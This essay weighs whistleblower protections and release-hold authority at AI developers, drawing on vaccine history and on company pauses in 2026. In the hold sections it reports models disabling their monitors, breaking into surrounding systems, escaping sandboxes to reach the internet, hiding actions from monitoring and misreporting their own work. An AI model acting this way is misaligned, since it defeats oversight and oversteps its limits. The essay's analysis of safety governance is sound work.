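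Staff at Google DeepMind can use their parent company's code of conduct, and Meta has its own; both offer anonymous reporting. These codes mainly cover misconduct such as bribery and harassment, so an employee who thinks an honest colleague has misread a test result may be unsure whether they apply. In its risk framework of August 2025, xAI said employees were protected if they reported imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. That promise is narrower, since few safety doubts concern an imminent threat.

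In each case, the company or someone it appoints investigates the complaint first. This makes sense for speed and secrecy, but it gives little reassurance to an employee whose complaint is about the chief executive.

Since January 2026, California law has required large developers, whatever their own policies, to give certain safety staff an anonymous reporting channel and to send the person who reported a monthly update. Developers must also share the reports with directors and officers at least every quarter, leaving out any director or officer accused in the report. A company may release a model several days after a doubt arises, so a monthly update, though tolerable for an investigation, may come after the release.

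### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. An older EU directive protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law, and since August 2026 it has expressly covered the AI Act. New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but staff there depend mainly on a general statute, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, for protection. Illinois also has a general Whistleblower Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

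| | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Lawsuit, injunction, legal fees |
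| EU directive | Workers, contractors, their staff, applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Depends on the member state, but must include interim relief and compensation |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
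| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety | A supervisor, a public agency or a court | Reinstatement, lost pay with interest, damages, legal fees |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees, and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security vulnerability, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The employer, federal agencies or Congress | Reinstatement, double lost pay, damages |

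SB 53 is the only American law in the table that was written for AI developers and is in force, and it covers the fewest people. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, through one of a few routes, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

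An employee may find it easier to report a breach of SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the framework promises a particular test before every release and a manager skips it, a tester can report that without estimating how many people might die. Staff therefore have a reason to want specific promises in the framework, although a company that wants to avoid such reports has a reason to keep it vague.

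An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also protects employees in any job who report a suspected breach of law. It would protect AI company employees whose duties don't involve safety, but only if they can point to a rule the company may have broken.

The European directive covers more people and sets clearer deadlines. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond on the substance within three months. A worker may go straight to a public authority, and then to the press if the authority fails to act in time. If there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, the worker may go to the press immediately. But the report must concern a breach of one of the laws the directive lists, or conduct that defeats their purpose. So a European researcher who believes that a model is dangerous but that the company has complied with the AI Act gets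 less protection from the directive than a colleague in New York with the same belief gets from section 740. Member states can go further than the directive, and France also protects people who report a threat to the public interest that breaks no law.

### The "contributing factor" test

An employer accused of retaliation can usually point to something else the employee did wrong. If she had to prove that she would have kept her job had she not reported a safety concern, she would often lose, because the employer holds most of the evidence about what it would have done.

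Under SB 53, an employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision to punish her, meaning that it played some part. Evidence such as timing, a manager's angry message, or milder treatment of colleagues for the same conduct can help show this. If she succeeds, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had not reported anything.

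Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than "more likely than not". The law doesn't give it a number, but suppose a judge treats it as 75 per cent. The judge thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an employee's report played some part in her dismissal, and a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Both can be true, because a decision can have more than one sufficient reason. If the employee had to prove that the report made the difference, she would lose, because the chance that it did is only 40 per cent. Under the contributing-factor test she wins, because she only has to show a more than 50 per cent chance that the report played a part, while the company has to reach 75 per cent to show that it would have dismissed her anyway.

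The test comes from federal law. In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee suing under a similar rule for financial whistleblowers didn't have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. An employer can lose even if the manager honestly believed he was dismissing a difficult colleague, if her report was part of what made her seem difficult. The decision concerned a federal statute, so California's courts needn't follow it when they interpret SB 53, but the two laws are worded similarly enough for lawyers to rely on the decision.

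Employers can fairly object that, under this rule, an employee who expects a poor review could file a report first, and the company would then need strong evidence to discipline her for anything. But the requirement of reasonable cause filters out invented dangers, and a company that records its reasons as problems arise and treats everyone alike should be able to meet the higher standard. The rule is hardest on companies that keep poor records, whose explanations courts have the most reason to doubt.

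The EU's directive is even more generous to workers. Once they show that they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted for properly justified reasons.

### Could a federal law remove state protection?

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban would have exempted laws that treat AI the same as other things. A similar ban would therefore threaten SB 53's whistleblower rules, which apply only to AI developers, more than New York's section 740 or the Illinois act, which also cover employers in other industries.

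A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 could indirectly weaken SB 53's whistleblower protection. Wiblin writes that the bill would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, and so would cancel most of the California, Illinois and New York AI laws. He does not list whistleblower protection, but SB 53 lets employees report two things, catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 itself. If a federal law removed the company's duty to publish and follow a framework, employees would have few breaches left to report. The tester who saw a manager skip a promised test would again have to argue that the omission created a catastrophic danger.

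Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law, so the final wording may change. A single federal standard could protect more people if it included something like Grassley's bill, which covers contractors and doesn't require that a law was broken. Readers of a new proposal should check whether it preserves state employment law and whether it replaces the safety duties that give employees something definite to report.

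### Two days before a release

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday a researcher on its risk team finds that in 4 of 600 test runs the model switched off the software monitoring it. She doesn't know why. She writes to the head of safety, attaches the records, and asks for a week to find out.

She won't get an answer through any formal process in time. If the company had copied the NRC's new rules, its fastest target would be 11 business days. SB 53 entitles her to an update within a month if she uses the anonymous channel. The law also lets her write to the attorney general without trying the company first, but her letter would not require anyone to delay the release.

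Her protection depends on what she reasonably believes. A model that disables its monitor could be escaping control, which is one of the routes to catastrophic risk that SB 53 lists. She would still need reasonable cause to believe this creates a specific and substantial danger on the scale the law requires, and 4 strange runs in 600 might or might not persuade a judge. Her position is stronger if the company's published framework commits it to investigating any such behaviour before release, because ignoring her finding might then be a breach. She should quote that commitment in her message. She should also write down why she thinks the danger is serious, since a court will ask what she believed at the time.

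The company releases the model on Thursday. Two weeks later it dismisses her for sending the test records to her personal e-mail account. The timing, together with a message in which her manager calls her "the Tuesday problem", would probably show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company may well still win if its evidence shows that it dismissed the last five people who sent similar records home, including some who never complained about anything, but it probably won't if it gave four of them only a warning. Either way, the case could take a year or more. The court could order the company to take her back, but it would not decide whether the model was safe to release.

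If she instead sends the records to a journalist or an outside safety group, SB 53 doesn't protect her, because neither is on its list of recipients. That gap matters for disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, which partly concerned contact with outside researchers. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of law.

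If the fault is dangerous but not catastrophic, she also loses much of her protection. A model that gives wrong advice about drug doses might kill 20 people without breaking any rule that applies to its developer. Twenty deaths are below SB 53's threshold, and section 1102.5 applies only if she suspects a breach of law. In New York she could rely on the danger to public health alone, but she would have to show that it was substantial and specific, which is hard when she has only a doubt and wants time to test it.

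Her colleague at the next desk ran half of the 600 tests and saw two of the four failures. SB 53 doesn't cover him because he works for a staffing agency, not the developer, although he has the same evidence and reason to worry. New York's law or the EU's directive might protect him if he worked in either place. In San Francisco, the company may not need to dismiss him, because his contract ends on Friday and it can decline to renew it.

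## Who has the power to hold a release

The caretaker phones the gas emergency service from home, as he said he would. The engineer who visits the school gets a low carbon monoxide reading, but someone has just opened the windows. Under his rules, yellow flames and soot are reason enough to act, so he turns the heaters off and labels them. Nobody may light them until a registered engineer has serviced them and tested the air with the windows shut. The head teacher protests that pupils have exams. The engineer sympathises, but he isn't responsible for the exams, so the heaters stay off and two classes move into the hall.

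The caretaker had a right to speak, which at best obliged others to listen, reply and leave him in his job. The engineer has hold authority, the recognised power to delay or stop a release until a stated condition is met.

### The parts of a hold

The usefulness of a hold depends first on who may order it. If only the chief executive can, a tester's doubt may be dropped at any level of management before it reaches them. If any tester can, the release stops immediately, even when the doubt is mistaken. An organisation can compromise by letting many people order a short hold but only a few extend it.

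The evidence required to hold a release matters as much as who has the power to hold it. The engineer needed only warning signs, not proof that anyone had been poisoned. It helps to write down which signs count before they appear, because people who argue about the standard on launch day already know which standard would stop the launch.

A time limit on a hold can favour either the tester or the managers, depending on what happens when it expires. Suppose a tester is allowed to hold a model for 48 hours. If the release then goes ahead unless someone renews the hold, managers only have to wait. If the hold continues until a manager signs to lift it, that manager has to take responsibility for the decision.

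The engineer's label would also mean little if the head could remove it. Someone who answers for the timetable may still judge a hold fairly. But students in Staw's study put more money into failing divisions when they had chosen those divisions themselves, which suggests that such a person will want stronger evidence for a hold than a newcomer would.

### Cutter's polio vaccine

On 12 April 1955, Thomas Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of Michigan, announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a field trial involving 1.8 million children. Government advisers reviewed the results and the manufacturers' records for about two and a half hours that afternoon. Oveta Culp Hobby, the secretary of health, education and welfare, then signed licences for five companies, including Cutter Laboratories of California.

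The vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Bernice Eddy tested it at the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control. Paul Offit recounts in *The Cutter Incident* (2005) that in 1954 three of the six Cutter lots she tested paralysed monkeys, which meant they contained live virus. She told William Workman, who ran the laboratory, but he did not tell the advisers. Manufacturers did not have to report lots they had thrown away after finding live virus.

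Reports of paralysed children reached Washington in late April. On 27 April, 15 days after the licensing, Surgeon General Leonard Scheele asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company complied that day. By the usual estimates, the vaccine gave about 40,000 people mild polio, paralysed around 200 and killed ten. Many of the victims caught the virus from a vaccinated child. Scheele halted all polio vaccination on 7 May and let it resume in stages.

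Eddy had more than a doubt, because she had a failed test, but her job was to test the vaccine and she had no power to hold it. Workman could have alerted the advisers. Hobby could have withheld Cutter's licence, but there is no sign that Hobby knew of a reason to. Eddy's results were a good reason to retest the lots that Cutter later sold, but they did not prove that those lots were dangerous, because the lots had passed the company's own tests.

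The trial's results allow a rough estimate of how many polio cases a hold would have caused. Polio struck 71 in every 100,000 children who received a dummy injection and 28 in every 100,000 who received the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 43 cases per 100,000. Roughly 400,000 people received Cutter's version. Withholding it for a whole polio season would have caused about 170 cases if none of them had received another company's vaccine, which is nearly as bad as what happened. A month's hold in spring, when polio was uncommon, would have caused about nine cases if a twentieth of the year's cases fell in that month. A hold on Cutter's vaccine also need not have stopped the other four companies from supplying theirs.

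### The two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020, before anyone knew whether the COVID-19 vaccines worked, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required trials to follow at least half their participants for at least two months after the final dose. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks.

The rule made it almost impossible to authorise a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. The New York Times reported on 5 October that White House officials, including the chief of staff, Mark Meadows, were blocking the guidance. The FDA put the same criteria in papers for a public meeting of its advisers, and on 6 October the White House let the guidance through. President Trump called the guidance a "political hit job". Peter Marks, who led the FDA's vaccine centre, had said in August that he would resign if the government approved a vaccine before anyone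 had shown it to be safe and effective.

Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the safety data. The FDA authorised it on 11 December, nine days after Britain. Based on those dates, the follow-up rule delayed the application by at most 11 days. The true delay may be longer, because Pfizer had dropped a planned early look at its results after discussions with the FDA and might otherwise have known several weeks sooner that the vaccine worked.

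If the 11-day hold delayed protection for 200,000 nursing-home residents, Covid was killing 5 in every 1,000 of them each week, and the vaccine would have prevented 80 per cent of those deaths, the delay would have led to about 1,250 deaths (200,000 × 0.005 × 11/7 × 0.8). The number of lives saved by keeping the rule is harder to estimate. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would accept a vaccine fell from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September, then recovered to 60 per cent in November. If keeping the rule persuaded even a small share of older people to accept vaccination, it could have prevented more deaths than it caused, but the polls can't show that the rule caused the recovery.

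The rule also could not exclude rare harms. If none of n people has a side effect, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that the true risk is below 3 ÷ n. About 18,900 people in Pfizer's main safety group received the vaccine, so a harm that affected fewer than one in 6,300 could easily have gone undetected. Doctors later found rare cases of heart inflammation, mostly in young men.

The hold's design helped protect it. The condition was public and numerical, and the officials who enforced it were not responsible for delivering a vaccine before the election. But the president could dismiss the FDA commissioner, so the agency's independence also depended on how much political damage the White House would have suffered by publicly overriding it.

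### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Among the roughly 6.8 million people who had received it, six women had developed a rare type of blood clot in the brain along with low platelet counts, and one had died. The recommendation was not binding, but states and pharmacies followed it almost at once.

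The agencies lifted the pause after ten days, once the CDC's advisers had voted 10 to 4 to resume. By then the agencies knew of 15 cases among about eight million people, or 1.9 per million, with the risk concentrated in women under 50. They had also warned doctors not to use heparin, the usual treatment for clots, because it could make this condition worse.

If only the people who missed a dose are counted, the pause probably did more harm than good. At the earlier pace, about 1.6 million people would have received the vaccine in those ten days, and about three of them would have developed the clots. Covid was killing about 700 Americans a day, or roughly two per million. At that rate, about 30 of 1.6 million people at average risk would die during ten more days without protection. The real number was probably smaller, because many of them could get one of the two other vaccines instead.

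The effect of the pause on public confidence is disputed. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who considered the vaccine safe fell from 52 to 37 per cent after the April announcement, while opinions of the other two vaccines barely changed. Critics pointed out that daily doses in the United States peaked around the time of the pause and then declined. But most of the people keenest to be vaccinated already had been, so demand would probably have fallen anyway. Defenders replied that people would have trusted the agencies less if they had learned later that officials knew about the clots and kept using the vaccine. The polls don't settle the dispute because they can't show how confidence would have changed without the pause.

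The agencies got useful answers during the ten days. In May 2022, after more cases had been recorded, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

### OpenAI's holds in 2026

No regulator decides whether an American company may release an AI model, so each company decides for itself whether to hold a release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the Hugging Face break-in the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's reasons were the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyber offence.

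On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until suitable safeguards were ready, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily, and there is no public evidence that anyone in government demanded the delay.

This is the clearest case of a written threshold causing a hold. OpenAI imposed the hold once it could no longer rule out that Astra was dangerous, without waiting for proof. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August under new security requirements. Four days later, it said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, with the model's strongest cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers. In one of the supporting tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual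 safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of attempts, while Astra did so in none. This result is encouraging unless Astra recognised that it was being tested.

The delay was expensive. Experts told Fortune that computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

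A second incident, on 20 September, led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily have used while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

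So the 11 days were useful, but OpenAI alone decided when to end them. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported, three weeks after training resumed. Outsiders who thought the repairs inadequate had no chance to object beforehand.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the clearest case of a release held over internal doubts. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't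 quite meet the bar". Rai (2026) quotes her at greater length in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

By then the researchers had test results, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a doubt that nobody could yet measure. The decision was also easier than most because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train further models from the same base. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported it as a cancelled release. That is a little different from a hold, since no published condition would bring the model back.

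| Hold | How long | Reason the company gave | Part played by an employee's doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Hugging Face break-in and evidence about Astra | Not known |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | From 7 August, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Possible Critical threshold | Not known |
| OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model's access to the internet | Not known |
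| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled, announced 28 September | Poor results for honesty and staying within scope | Researchers raised concerns during testing |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier training environments | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Work on alignment and security | Not known |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model's training | At least six weeks | Work on alignment and security | Not known |

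The two employees' e-mails to OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring did not lead to a hold, according to Frenkel and colleagues, but the discovery of the break-in led to one within days. An incident is much harder to dismiss than a warning, but a hold prompted by an incident comes after the harm.

Pressure from staff and outsiders may also have contributed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. That is his opinion, and OpenAI gave other reasons. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development on the same day that OpenAI announced the end of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was too late to have influenced the decision.

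OpenAI promises to slow or stop work that poses an unacceptable risk, but the executives who judge the risk also have a product to sell. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, describes concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for allowing the restructuring. In the campaign's view, the most important is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. This is a partial remedy, because a director who follows the rule can disregard the launch date, but only if someone tells the board about the doubt in time.

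### Anthropic's pauses and its revised promise

In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that the safeguards it described made it unnecessary to pause its most capable models. Its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. On 31 August, the company disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. These positions are compatible because a company can close some training environments without pausing the model. The incidents most likely prompted these measures, but it isn't known whether staff had asked for the environments to be closed earlier.

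The later delay of at least six weeks had a different cause, if Amodei is right that no safety incident prompted it. Apart from GPT-6.1 Astra, it is the only hold in the table that did not follow an incident or a threshold, so it is the most likely to reflect someone's judgement about unproven dangers, though Amodei did not say whose.

Anthropic softened its commitment on pausing in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The change also makes it harder for an employee to argue for a hold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies at leading companies set conditions for halting development and deployment, so under the old policy an employee could argue that the company had not met its condition. Under the new one, she may also have to show that pausing makes sense while rivals continue, which a tester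 is poorly placed to do.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the developer to argue that its system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used the method first. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should have to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

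OpenAI published its own safety guidelines for training runs on 28 September. 卜 describes the procedure in a Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team in charge of a run writes a safety case covering the model's alignment, the sandboxes that contain it and the monitoring that would catch misbehaviour. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. A new flaw that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

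This procedure would have helped Boisjoly by giving him time to write his dissent and requiring his managers to answer it. The automatic pause is also valuable because nobody has to be brave to invoke it. But an ordinary researcher still has no veto, and at least one veto holder, the research head, has a strong interest in the run going ahead.

Giving each of several people a veto catches more dangers and causes more false alarms. Suppose three leaders review each run independently, and each would stop 60 per cent of dangerous runs and 10 per cent of safe ones. If any one of them can stop a run, together they stop 94 per cent of dangerous runs (1 − 0.4³) and 27 per cent of safe ones (1 − 0.9³). If two must agree, the figures fall to 65 and 3 per cent. If 4 runs in 100 are dangerous, the leaders would stop nearly all four when any one leader can stop a run, along with about 26 safe runs. If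 checking each took three days, the false alarms would take 78 days of training time.

That objection is serious, though it is weaker when a hold is short and affects one run than when it stops everyone's work. The calculation also assumes that the three judge independently, which is doubtful if they work for the same chief executive and have read the same document.

Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, would extend the veto to the board and members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all of it. He called the guidelines a good list but doubted that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI itself calls full safety cases "aspirational" because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

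The tests that support a safety case are also weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to get results that show much beyond a test's particular settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said this gets harder as researchers move from a single model to many agents working together. A well-organised safety case can therefore still be wrong. It may be most useful to someone with doubts as a list of the company's assumptions, because she can challenge one of them without having to predict a disaster.

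By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that the new requirements were slowing its releases. It is not publicly known whether any leader has used the veto.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator doesn't lose a promotion if a launch is delayed. METR and Redwood Research piloted outside evaluation at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* also reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive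 information from the summary released to the public.

Companies fear that evaluators will leak secrets to rivals. During the pilot, OpenAI accompanied the evaluators and gave them devices that never left the building. These precautions seem reasonable, and the evaluators still found faults. OpenAI's right to redact is harder to defend, because the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. Apollo Research's newer agreement is better on this point. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions.

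The agreements of 16 November, which thezvi describes in detail, are narrow in other ways. Apollo has a team of six for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that stay internal. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety rules. A second Transluce project, planned for early 2027, would include information about how test results influence releases.

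Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but it would have more to lose than METR from a damaging report.

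None of the announced terms lets an evaluator delay a release. Evaluators can make a hold more likely by finding a fault before launch or by making it embarrassing to proceed. For both, the timing of their report matters more than the depth of their access. A report published a month after release is useful mainly for the next model.

### Competitors who do not stop

A company that holds a release may lose customers to one that doesn't. On 1 September, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic released updated models that intervened less often, with a drop of 85 per cent on medical and biological questions, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Anthropic was responding to complaints about needless refusals, so its change may have removed false alarms without adding much danger. But customers could still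 see which company was easier to work with, and both were preparing to go public.

After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond by withholding its own most powerful new models until the end of the year or until a rival caught up. He thought Anthropic would lose little because it already had the lead. Such informal restraint is fragile because either company can end it without warning. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks temporary pauses by single companies are not enough and wants governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems.

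The companies have begun to propose something between the two. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. On 1 December OpenAI called for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but did not say where the first threshold should lie or what a company would have to show to pass it.
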